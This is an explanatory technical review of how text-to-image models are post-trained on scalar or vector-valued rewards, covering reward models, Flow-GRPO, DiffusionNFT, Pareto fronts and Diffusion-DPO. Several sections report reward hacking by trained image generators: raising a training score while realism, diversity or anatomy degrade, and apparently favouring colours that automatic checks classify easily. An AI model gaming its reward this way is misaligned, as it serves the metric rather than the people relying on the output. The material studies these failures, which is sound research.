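# Scalar and vector-valued rewards in training text-to-image models from human feedback

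## How do image generators learn from several rewards?

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images. The trained model can draw almost anything, but it may draw three giraffes when the prompt asks for four, garble the lettering on a sign, or produce an unattractive picture that matches the prompt. Developers therefore often add a second phase, called post-training, in which an automatic scorer grades the model's images and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring images more likely.

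Separate scorers exist for many aspects of image quality, such as how well an image follows the prompt, how attractive it looks, and how often people would pick it over another image. Training usually combines these scores into one number per image, called a scalar reward. Some researchers argue that using a single number makes models brittle and biases them towards certain qualities or certain people. They propose a vector-valued reward, a list of scores that are kept separate for at least part of training.

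Adding rewards into a single number can lose information, but that is only one possible reason a quality of the images suffers. Developers may have used too few rewards, so that none of them measured that quality. The reward models, the networks that score the images, may also misjudge them, and keeping their scores separate in a vector would not correct those errors.

### From human choices to a score

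Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which image researchers adopted from work on language models, has three stages. First, people compare outputs. Researchers then train a reward model to predict those comparisons. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the generator so that its outputs score higher on the reward model, which can grade far more images than people could.

Comparisons are not scores, and the Bradley–Terry model supplies the bridge. It assumes that each image $x$ has a hidden score $f(c,x)$ for a prompt $c$, and that the chance of a person preferring one image to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

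$$P(x_i \succ x_j \mid c) = \sigma\big(f(c,x_i)-f(c,x_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two images with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring image's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) fitted a model of this kind to images in *ImageReward*. Annotators ranked four to nine images per prompt, and each ranking yielded a set of winner–loser pairs. Training minimised the average of $-\log \sigma(f(c,x_{\text{win}})-f(c,x_{\text{lose}}))$ over these pairs. This loss is large when the rejected image scores higher.

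Under this formula, adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes no probability, so the scores have no natural zero, and a point on one reward model's scale has no fixed equivalent on another's. For example, images that score about 1 on ImageReward typically score in the low twenties on PickScore.

### What the common rewards measure

CLIPScore is the oldest of the widely used scores. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that map images and captions into the same space. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) describes the score as the cosine similarity between the two resulting vectors. The score is high when the picture and text are about the same thing, but CLIP on its own predicts human preference poorly.

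PickScore and HPS v2 both start from CLIP and retrain it on human choices. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application where people typed their own prompts and picked the better of two images or declared a tie. PickScore, trained on 583,747 of these examples, predicted held-out choices with 70.5% accuracy. Human annotators reached 68.0%, but they were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the original user wanted. The researchers also noticed that PickScore often chose prettier images than CLIP did, even though these were sometimes less faithful to the prompt.

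For HPS v2, Wu and colleagues hired 57 contractors and collected 798,090 choices between images, which included real photographs and the output of nine generators. HPS v2.1 and v3 now also serve as rewards. HPS v3 is built on a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. ImageReward's dataset is smaller, at 136,892 compared pairs, and its annotators followed a written rulebook.

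The LAION aesthetic predictor is much simpler. It is a linear regression on CLIP's image features that estimates how attractive a picture is, regardless of the prompt. GenEval measures only whether the image matches the prompt, using an object detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions. When it is used as a training reward for counting, the reward is $1-|N_{\text{gen}}-N_{\text{ref}}|/N_{\text{ref}}$, so an image with three giraffes instead of the requested four scores 0.75. A similar rule-based reward uses optical character recognition (OCR) to measure how closely the lettering in an image matches the requested text.

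*DRM* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared how often the learned scores matched people's choice of image on test data from three projects.

| Score | What it is meant to capture | ImageReward test set | Pick-a-Pic | HPS v2 test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Match between image and text | 57.1% | 60.8% | 65.1% |
| Aesthetic predictor | Attractiveness alone | 57.4% | 56.8% | 76.8% |
| ImageReward | Overall preference, by rulebook | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% |
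| PickScore | Overall preference of app users | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% |
| HPS v2 | Overall preference of contractors | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% |

The aesthetic predictor scores 56.8% on Pick-a-Pic, the same as Kirstain and colleagues' random baseline. On the HPS v2 data it beats CLIP by more than eleven points, even though it ignores the prompt. The contractors may have cared mostly about looks. Another possible explanation is that the HPS v2 test set mixes strong generators with weak ones, so the better picture is often better in every respect, including looks. Either way, "human preference" means something different in each dataset.

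One response to weak predictors is to train them on more data. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trains a Bradley–Terry reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a public site where users compare models without seeing their names. The reward model still gives each image a single score.

### How a generator turns noise into a picture

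All these rewards score a finished image, but the generator makes that image gradually. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise that has been mixed into real images. Flow matching, a closely related method, uses a straight line between an image $x_0$ and pure noise $x_1$, so a partly noised image is $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$. The network $v_\theta$ predicts the velocity along that line, $v=x_1-x_0$. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and follows the predicted velocity back to $t=0$ in a few dozen steps.

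### One Flow-GRPO update

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm from language models that evaluates each output relative to others for the same prompt. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) adapted it to flow matching. A flow sampler is deterministic, so the starting noise fixes the picture, but reinforcement learning needs variety and a probability for each step. Flow-GRPO therefore adds fresh noise at every step, with a correction that keeps the overall distribution of images the same. Each step becomes a draw from a normal distribution, and its probability is easy to compute.

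1. The current model generates a group of images for one prompt. Liu and colleagues use 24, with 10 denoising steps each in place of the 40 used at test time. The pictures come out rough, but the algorithm needs only to compare them.
2. The reward function scores each finished image, giving $R_1,\dots,R_G$.
3. The algorithm converts scores to advantages, which say how much better each image did than its group: $\hat A_i = (R_i-\text{mean}(R))/\text{std}(R)$.
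4. For every denoising step, it computes the ratio $\rho$ between the probability of that step under the updated model and under the model that generated the image. It then maximises $\min\big(\rho \hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_i\big)$. Steps that led to above-average images become more likely and the others less likely. The clipping removes any gain from moving too far in a single update.
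5. It subtracts a penalty for drifting from the original model.

Only comparisons within a group count, so if a reward gives every picture of a giraffe ten extra points, nothing changes. Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) point out in *CANDOR* that the Flow-GRPO code scales the update by dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, although the formula uses the group's. All the steps that produce an image share the same advantage, whether they were good or bad, which Zhang and colleagues criticise as imprecise credit assignment.

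The drift penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For flow matching, it reduces to a weighted squared difference between the velocities that the trained and original models predict, multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$. Liu and colleagues tested its effect by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model with 2.5 billion parameters, on the GenEval reward with and without the penalty. Both versions raised GenEval accuracy from 0.63 to 0.95. On DeQA, an image-quality score not used in training, the penalised model scored 4.01, close to its starting value of 4.07, while the unpenalised one fell to 2.77. This is an example of reward hacking, in which the training reward rises while the quality that people care about stalls or falls.

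With PickScore as the reward, removing the penalty instead made the model settle into one style and draw nearly the same picture from different random seeds. The image-quality scores stayed high, which Liu and colleagues think happened because those scores overlap with PickScore. This suggests that a held-out evaluator, one not used as a training reward, can miss a failure if it is too similar to the training reward.

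### The DiffusionNFT loss

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, dropped the step-by-step probabilities. Their method also generates a group and scores it, but then squeezes each reward into a number $r$ between 0 and 1:

$$r=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{R-\text{mean}(R)}{Z},-1,1\right)$$

where $Z$ sets the scale. An average image gets 0.5. The method adds noise to the finished image again and trains on an ordinary flow-matching loss with two branches:

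$$\mathcal L = r\,\|v^+-v\|^2+(1-r)\,\|v^--v\|^2$$

Here $v^+=(1-\beta)v_{\text{old}}+\beta v_\theta$ and $v^-=(1+\beta)v_{\text{old}}-\beta v_\theta$, where $v_{\text{old}}$ is the velocity from the model that generated the image. This $\beta$ is a strength setting, unrelated to the drift penalty. When $\beta=1$, $v^+$ is the new model's prediction and $v^-$ is the reflection of that prediction on the other side of the old one. Training on a good image then moves the new model towards reproducing it, while training on a bad image moves $v^-$ towards that image and so moves the new model away from it.

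Rewards collapsed almost immediately when training left out the negative branch. When training included it, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without its usual sampling aid improved from 0.24 to 0.98 on GenEval within about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95.

### Weighted sums and the Pareto front

Both algorithms expect one number per image. The standard way to supply it from $M$ rewards is the weighted sum, or linear scalarisation:

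$$R = w_1r_1+w_2r_2+\dots+w_Mr_M$$

Zheng and colleagues used a simple weighted sum. They gave PickScore, CLIPScore and HPS v2.1 equal weight, after dividing PickScore by 26 to put it on roughly the same scale as the others, and added the GenEval or the OCR reward in stages that used the matching prompts. The final model beat the base model at its usual settings on all five training rewards. It also did better on three held-out scores, including the aesthetic score, which rose from 5.36 to 6.01, and ImageReward, which rose from 0.85 to 1.49. ImageReward was trained on much the same kind of comparison as two of the training rewards, so its agreement with them is weaker evidence than it looks. Training in stages also provided some of the balance that would otherwise have had to come from the weights. Still, a weighted sum with almost no tuning improved every score they measured, so any alternative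 should be compared with it.

The alternative starts from the reward vector, which is the same list before anybody adds it up: $\mathbf r=(r_1,\dots,r_M)$. Vectors do not line up from worst to best as numbers do, but some comparisons are still clear. One image Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. The images that no other available image dominates form the Pareto front. Suppose a model draws three images for one prompt, with these invented scores:

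| Image | Prompt adherence | Aesthetics | Sum with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

B dominates C because it is better on both rewards. Neither A nor B dominates the other, and C does not dominate A, so the front consists of A and B. With equal weights, A and B have the same weighted sum. Flow-GRPO would give each an advantage of +0.71 and C one of −1.41, so it would reinforce a faithful, plain picture as strongly as an attractive one that only half matches the prompt. A weighted sum with positive weights always ranks an image above any image it dominates, so C can never overtake B. But it does not always rank images on the front above the rest. If most of the weight is on aesthetics, C overtakes A.

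The same definitions apply to whole models. *ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson and colleagues, 2026) defines one model as dominating another if its average reward is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. The model-level front is what matters to someone choosing a model to release. It differs from the front within a batch of 24 pictures, and a method that picks good images from a batch does not automatically produce a model on the model-level front.

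### Four places where judgements merge

The weighted sum is the visible step in aggregation, but a good deal of merging happens before a developer writes it down, and more happens afterward.

A rater who ranks images already combines several criteria into one judgment. Wu and colleagues note that text alignment and visual attractiveness can favor different images, and each of their contractors had to decide individually how to weigh the two. Xu and colleagues wrote a weighting rule into their instructions, which tell annotators that fidelity and harmlessness usually outweigh alignment with the prompt, except when an image matches the text clearly better and is only slightly worse otherwise. The same annotators also rated alignment, fidelity and overall quality separately on seven-point scales, which produced a small vector of scores, but the reward model was trained on the rankings.

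Reward models also merge the preferences of different raters. PickScore was trained on choices from 4,375 people, but its only inputs are a prompt and an image, so it can't adjust its score to the user. Those people probably differ in their preferences, judging by other datasets. Xu and colleagues' annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs. In the HPS v2 data, agreement ranged from 61.6% to 93.1% depending on which two generators were compared, and it tended to be lower when the two were of similar quality. Some of the disagreement is surely carelessness and some is taste, but a Bradley–Terry model with one score for everybody treats both the same way. It gives the same near-zero score difference to a pair of images that divides users into two groups with strong opposing preferences as to a pair nobody cares about. Pick-a-Pic keeps anonymous user identifiers, so researchers can fit a separate reward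 for each user. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) describes doing this for the 631 users with the most recorded choices and testing each reward on 50 held-out pairs.

The reward formula is the third place where judgments are combined, and the only one where the developer chooses the weights openly. PickScore, HPS v2.1 and ImageReward formally make a reward vector when listed together, but each score already blends how an image looks with how faithfully it follows the prompt, averaged over a group of people. Keeping the three scores separate therefore does not recover separate scores for looks and faithfulness, or the judgments of individual people.

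The last step is the training update. In what Golan and colleagues call early scalarisation, the algorithm sums the raw rewards before computing anything else, so each image has a single advantage. In late scalarisation, the algorithm computes an advantage or a loss for each reward, usually after normalising each reward separately, and then combines the results. Image A in the table above would have a positive advantage for adherence and a negative one for aesthetics until the two were combined.

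ParetoSlider uses late scalarisation. It computes one DiffusionNFT loss per reward and adds the losses with weights $\omega_m$ that sum to one. Because the DiffusionNFT loss is linear in $r$, this weighted sum equals a single loss with $r$ replaced by the weighted average $\sum_m \omega_m r_m$, where $r_m$ is the normalised and clipped score for reward $m$. For a fixed set of weights, then, this kind of late scalarisation differs from early scalarisation only in that each reward is normalised and clipped separately before the averaging.

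## Does training on one score make image models brittle?

An image model is brittle if its improvement disappears after a change that should not matter. Researchers can test for this with new prompts that call for the same skills, a held-out evaluator, or human judges. Liu and colleagues' run without a drift penalty was brittle in this sense, because its DeQA score fell while its GenEval accuracy rose.

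Gao, Schulman and Hilton described this pattern earlier, for language models, in their 2023 paper on scaling laws for reward-model over-optimisation. They found that true quality first rises and then falls as training on a learned reward continues. A reward can therefore be expected to fail when a developer trains a model hard enough on it. The choice between scalar and vector-valued rewards depends on why it fails. If the developer used too few rewards, adding the missing one should fix the problem. If summing the rewards causes the failure, a model trained on the sum should lose something that models trained on the separate rewards had. If a reward model scores images inaccurately, the flaws should appear in images that it scores highly.

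### Training one model on different rewards

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, an open model that both interprets and produces images, in four runs with different rewards and compared the results. The first run used HPS, the human preference score. The second used Grounding DINO, an object detector, to check that the requested objects were present. The third used ORM, a fine-tuned multimodal language model that judges whether a picture matches its prompt. The fourth combined HPS and Grounding DINO. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, and the researchers tracked eight scores throughout.

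Each single reward mostly improved the scores closest to it. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the scores for correct objects and prompt match. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised object scores but lowered preference, aesthetic and DeQA scores. No single reward consistently raised PickScore or UnifiedReward, a learned score meant to cover both quality and prompt match. The HPS run became unstable, and its scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200.

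The pictures showed matching biases. The HPS-trained model produced vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours, but often placed objects less accurately and drew them less faithfully. The models trained on Grounding DINO or ORM drew simpler scenes with the objects in the middle, which made the objects easy to detect but the pictures less varied and less realistic. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows a similar problem with HPS v3, which gave a high score to an image that broke specific requirements of its prompt. When Hong and colleagues combined HPS with Grounding DINO, the scores rose more steadily, but the pictures still looked saturated.

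Every run produced malformed objects or bodies, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether the rewards could detect such faults, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with a clean picture and a flawed one for the same prompt. They gave a score model one point when it rated the clean picture higher and half a point for a tie, so random guessing would average 0.50.

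| Score model | Share of points on the 202 pairs | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 0.39 | 0 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 0.42 | 0 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 0.51 | 0 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 0 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 149 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.58 | 143 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 | 92 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 7 |
| ArtifactReward | 0.80 | 2 |

HPS did little better than chance, and the aesthetic predictor did worse. Grounding DINO and ORM gave most pairs identical scores, which is reasonable for tools that check whether the right things are present. Liu and colleagues' penalised Flow-GRPO model almost kept its DeQA score, but given DeQA's 0.51 here, it could have missed broken anatomy in the model's images.

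This table is evidence of missing or inaccurate rewards, not of a problem with adding rewards together. If HPS and Grounding DINO both give the same score whether a racket is bent or straight, no rule for combining their scores can distinguish the two images.

### What combining rewards and adding ArtifactReward did

Hong and colleagues then tested the trained models on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge, such as a request for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival. GPT-4o, which was not one of the training rewards, scores each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics. The overall score weights these at 70%, 20% and 10%, respectively. The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro.

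| Training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall | Overall with ArtifactReward added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 | – |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 | 0.488 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 | 0.469 | 0.494 |
| ORM | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 | 0.485 | 0.512 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 | 0.516 | 0.523 |
| Four rewards (T2I-R1) | 0.466 | 0.593 | 0.673 | 0.516 | 0.535 |

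The HPS row is a clear case of brittleness. Training made the images prettier but less realistic and less faithful, and the overall score fell below the untrained model's. In the smaller version of Janus-Pro, with 1 billion parameters, training on HPS alone instead raised all three WISE scores, with realism rising from 0.355 to 0.452. Training on Grounding DINO alone also raised all three, although it had lowered the aesthetic and preference scores in the training curves. The small model started with much lower scores, so perhaps almost any reward helped it. Whether a reward causes damage evidently depends on the model, the prompts and the evaluator, as well as on the reward.

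Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave better results than either alone on all three of the 7-billion-parameter model's WISE scores. The second reward repaired much of the damage from the first, whereas we would expect the opposite if merging rewards caused the failure. T2I-R1, an existing recipe that adds a question-answering model and ORM to those two rewards, did no better overall than the two-reward combination on the large model, but did better on the small one. Hong and colleagues did not train a model that kept the rewards separate, so we cannot tell from their experiment whether a vector would have gained more.

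ArtifactReward, their remedy for the malformed objects, is another scalar reward. It is the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The researchers left the model unchanged and used an automatic procedure to improve the wording of the question, starting with a one-line version and about 200 labelled images. In each round, a language model examined images misclassified with the current question and suggested revisions, and the procedure kept the versions that best separated flawed images from clean ones. The final question includes instructions to look for blending errors and misplaced objects and to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

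When Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to HPS, the large model's realism score on WISE rose from 0.475 to 0.661, above the untrained model's 0.547. Its aesthetic score fell from 0.653 to 0.582, which the researchers attribute to less exaggerated colour. The overall WISE score rose in every setting, for both sizes of model. The large model also improved on EvalAlign, a separate test of whether image content is faithful to reality. It scored 0.854 when trained on HPS alone, 1.068 with ArtifactReward added and 0.869 with no training.

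The benefit was smaller where the model already had several rewards. For HPS with Grounding DINO on the large model, WISE rose only from 0.516 to 0.523, and LMM4LMM, a benchmark with two fine-tuned language-model judges, barely changed (from 1.016 to 1.015). All these benchmarks use a model as the judge, so they give only indirect evidence that people would prefer the images. Still, an extra reward corrected much of a fault that the existing rewards could not detect, without requiring a vector-valued reward. Ban and colleagues found that some reward models encourage garbled text that nobody requested, and they similarly added a reward to their own training to check for it.

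### The CLIP-only run

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on CLIP alone and tracked its scores on three other reward models. ICT, like CLIP, is meant to measure how well an image matches its text, while HPS and HP are meant to measure human preference. They also checked how often each reward model predicted which of two images people preferred, using data from Pick-a-Pic and Pick-High, a set of high-quality images.

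| Reward model | Accuracy on human choices | Change after 200 steps | After 300 steps | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (training reward) | 60.30% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 87.58% | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 72.88% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 88.47% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

The percentages are hard to compare because some scores vary much more than others. The untrained model and all the finished models in the paper have HP scores between 0.774 and 0.778. A fall of 4.38% from 0.78 takes HP to about 0.75, far outside that range. The HPS loss, about 0.007 points, is roughly half of what the same generator gained from training directly on HPS.

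Almost half of the CLIP gain came in the first 200 steps, when the preference scores had hardly changed, and the trade-off appeared later. Ba and colleagues compared finished methods using the best checkpoint from each run. The best CLIP-only checkpoint had a higher average HPS than the original model (0.292 against 0.286) and nearly the same HP. The run therefore shows what happens when training continues too long on one weak reward, not that better prompt match must reduce human preference.

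The training method probably contributed too. Ba and colleagues used DRaFT-K, which calculates the reward's gradients (how small changes to the image would change the reward) and uses them to update the generator directly. Flow-GRPO uses only the score. *Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, a 2024 paper that Hong and colleagues discuss, suggested that access to these gradients makes reward hacking easier.

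Ba and colleagues argue that reward models that predict human choices poorly are more prone to hacking. CLIP's low accuracy fits this explanation, but other results in the paper complicate it. ICT and HP predict human choices between ordinary images almost equally well, yet as training on CLIP alone made the images more unusual, the ICT score rose by 6.16% while the HP score fell by 4.38%. The accuracy test also has a weakness, because ICT, HP and the Pick-High data all come from an earlier paper with the same lead author.

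The more accurate models could also produce bad images when training went too far. In Ba and colleagues' examples, CLIP led to pixelated textures and lost detail, HPS to over-saturation and vertical stripes, HP to artifacts at edges and unnatural colour transitions, and ICT to smooth images without depth. ICT's failures were the mildest. In the first phase of the researchers' optimal transport method, which trained on all four jointly, HPS caused a visible breakdown by step 200, while CLIP, the less accurate of the two, did so only at step 600. Accuracy on existing images is therefore a useful but incomplete guide to how long a reward can be used in training before the images break down.

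The CLIP-only run is evidence against using one narrow reward, and against choosing CLIP as that reward. It can't show that adding rewards together is a mistake, because it used only one.

### New prompts with human labels

The evidence so far comes largely from automatic scores. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) tested Liu and colleagues' public Flow-GRPO checkpoint on 398 new prompts. The checkpoint was trained on GenEval with the drift penalty. Of the new prompts, 258 combine familiar objects in harder ways, such as five teddy bears or a green laptop left of a pink pizza. The other 140 name objects that GenEval's detector cannot recognise, such as a crown right of a sunflower.

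Two automatic judges checked the images, and an image counted as correct only if both passed it. One was a vision-language model that answered questions about each object, count, colour and position. The other applied GenEval's rules to the output of a different object detector. Three people who had no part in designing the study also labelled images without knowing which model had made them. One of them guessed the model for 48 images and got 20 right, no better than chance, so the trained model's images were not obviously recognisable.

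| Prompts | Judged by | Original model correct | Flow-GRPO model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 553 original GenEval prompts | GenEval reward | 65.1% | 93.3% |
| 398 new prompts | Both automatic judges | 41.2% | 68.0% |
| 258 with familiar objects | Both automatic judges | 27.2% | 54.6% |
| 140 with unfamiliar objects | Both automatic judges | 67.1% | 92.8% |
| 398 new prompts | People | 58.0% | 79.1% |
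| 79 that ask for a position | People | 26.6% | 92.4% |
| 319 that do not | People | 65.8% | 75.9% |

The improvement from training on a single narrow reward largely carried over to new prompts. Automatic judging showed a gain of 27 points on these prompts, close to the 28 points on the original benchmark, and the gain was about as large for objects that the reward could not recognise. People found a smaller gain of 21 points. Most of it came from prompts that specify a position, which the trained model learned to follow and the original model rarely could.

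The gain was much smaller on prompts that ask for two kinds of object, each in a given number, such as three books and four bottles. The share of correct images rose only from 9.9% to 16.1%. Flow-GRPO's training prompts specify a number for only one kind of object. Bhatnagar suggests this may be the reason but did not test it. If so, the developer could fix the problem by varying the prompts, without changing the reward.

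Training also reduced variety. Bhatnagar measured this on 32 images per prompt with the Vendi score, which estimates how many clearly different images a set contains. The score fell from 4.9 for the original model at its usual settings to 3.1 for the trained model. GenEval cannot detect this loss because it scores each image separately, and a vector of scores that are each computed from a single image cannot detect it either. The LAION aesthetic score was essentially unchanged, at 5.45 for a random image from the original model and 5.44 for one from the trained model.

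Bhatnagar also tested the checkpoint that Liu and colleagues trained without the drift penalty, which had matched the penalised one on GenEval. On the new prompts, it produced correct images 58.1% of the time, against 68.5% for the penalised checkpoint on the same seeds. Most of the difference came from prompts that do not specify a position. The two runs may have differed in other ways, such as length, so this is not a clean test of the penalty, but both used the same single reward and one transferred much better than the other.

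The new prompts all keep GenEval's phrasing, which also appeared in training. In *PromptRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model reword the GenEval prompts while preserving their meaning, and compared scores on the original and reworded prompts.

| Model | Original wording | Reworded | Gain over Stable Diffusion 3, original wording | Gain, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
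| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.58 | 0.63 | – | – |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

Rewording the prompts helped the untrained model and hurt both trained ones, cutting their advantage by about half. Wang and colleagues call this prompt overfitting, meaning that the trained models had learned to respond to particular phrasings in addition to the underlying request. Some rewritten prompts may have been harder because they asked for extra detail, but that would not explain why the untrained model improved.

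Both trained models lost 11 points. The Flow-GRPO model was trained on the GenEval reward alone, while Zheng and colleagues trained their final DiffusionNFT model on a weighted sum of several rewards. If that was the version tested, the additional rewards neither caused nor removed the sensitivity to wording. A narrow set of training prompts explains it better. Wang and colleagues' own method trains a language model to vary the prompts during reinforcement learning, and they report a GenEval score of 0.97.

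### When the judges are wrong

Bhatnagar mainly compared the trained model with best-of-N sampling, a simpler way to get correct images. This method draws several images from the original model and keeps the one that a separate model, called the picker, rates highest. If training only makes the original model's good images more common, drawing more images from the original model should work just as well.

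For prompts that didn't specify a position, three images from the original model included a correct one about as often as a single image from the trained model was correct. For prompts that did, eight images from the original model included a correct one only 51.9% of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 92.4% of the time. With up to 128 attempts per prompt, the trained model produced a correct image for 20 prompts that the original model failed on, and the original model did so for three that the trained model failed on. With 1,024 attempts, the original model succeeded on half of those 20.

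It is impractical for people to inspect every image, so Bhatnagar also had a vision-language model choose one of 16. Judges then compared that image with one from the trained model and disagreed about which was better.

| Judged by | Best of 16 from original model | One image from trained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 points |
| Detector-based judge | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 points |
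| Vision-language judge | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 points |

The detector-based judge exaggerated the benefit of training because it rejected a larger share of the original model's correct images. It passed 89.7% of the trained model's correct images but only 78.9% of the correct images selected from the original model. Most of the difference came from its colour check, which uses the same colour classifier as the GenEval reward. On prompts with familiar objects, the gap was wider for the GenEval reward itself, which passed about 84% of the trained model's correct images and about 60% of those selected from the original model. Bhatnagar suggests that the model may have learned to use colours that such checks classify easily. Replacing the shared classifier with a different one reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

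The vision-language judge made the opposite mistake. It passed 34.7% of the wrong images selected from the original model, compared with 18.8% of the trained model's wrong images. Because the picker was also a vision-language model, taking its top choice out of 16 images tended to select errors that such models miss. A judge four times as large had the same bias.

A second check, using new images and a plan fixed in advance, confirmed the human result, with a gap of 6.5 points in the trained model's favour. Human raters therefore saw a real improvement from training, but a developer who relied on a judge similar to the reward model would have overestimated the trained model's advantage over best-of-16 by several points. This checkpoint was trained on only one reward, so the error comes from the reward model and similar models, not from adding rewards together.

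## What is lost when one label covers several qualities?

The models in the previous section learned from scores, but many image models learn directly from people's comparisons. A rater making a comparison merges several qualities into one judgment, even though the comparison involves no weights or sum.

### What Diffusion-DPO learns from one pair

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), another method from language models, trains on preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. It starts from the same aim as reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, which is to maximise a reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model. The best possible model under that aim has $p^*(x\mid c)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(c,x)/\beta}$, which can be solved for the reward:

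$$r(c,x)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}+\text{a term that depends only on } c$$

A model's probabilities imply a reward for every image. DPO inserts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the prompt-only term cancels, and trains the model to predict the human choices.

The probability that a diffusion model assigns to a finished image is impractical to compute, so Wallace and colleagues' Diffusion-DPO uses denoising errors instead. It adds noise to an image and asks the model to predict that noise. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the trained model's squared error on image $x$ minus the reference model's. For a winner $x^w$ and a loser $x^l$, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preference*, give the loss as

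$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(-\kappa\,[\Delta(x^w)-\Delta(x^l)]\big)$$

where $\kappa$ combines $\beta$, the number of denoising steps and a weighting. The loss falls when the model gets better at denoising the winner, or worse at denoising the loser. Wallace and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an open model, using more than 851,000 comparisons from Pick-a-Pic, according to the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025).

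*Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) shows a pair of images in which the qualities conflict. The prompt calls for two boats on a river, and the more attractive image matches it less well. Suppose that image has only one boat and a rater still prefers it overall. At the start of training both $\Delta$ values are zero, so the model gives the winner a 50% chance. The first update reduces the error on the one-boat image and increases it on the two-boat image. These errors cover the whole picture, including both the boats and the light on the water, and the label doesn't distinguish between them. For this prompt, the update therefore pushes the model towards attractive light and away from the correct number of boats.

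Other raters will choose the faithful image in other pairs, so over a large dataset the model should learn roughly the trade-off that the raters made on average. That is reasonable, since this rater did prefer the one-boat picture. But the label doesn't record the reason for the choice, so the model needs many more pairs to learn which feature mattered, and a developer who later wants a different trade-off can't work it out from the labels.

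### How often the qualities disagree

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, used an aesthetic predictor, CLIP, HPS v2 and PickScore to add four automatic labels to the human label on each image pair in Pick-a-Pic v2. Only about 18% of pairs had no conflict among the five labels, compared with about 6% if each label were decided by a coin toss.

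The human label had a correlation of 0.26 with PickScore, 0.13 with CLIP and 0.01 with the aesthetic predictor. The last figure means that the label and the predictor are unrelated, not that they conflict, as Jang and colleagues conclude. The aesthetic predictor had also already done no better than the random baseline on Pick-a-Pic, so some of the measured conflict is probably the predictor's error.

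The paper also examines pairs on which the human label and the aesthetic predictor disagree. The implied reward of a model trained with Diffusion-DPO agreed with the aesthetic predictor on only about 35% of these pairs, which the paper describes as degradation. A model that had learned the human labels perfectly would agree with the predictor on none of them, so the result mainly confirms that Diffusion-DPO learns the labels it is given.

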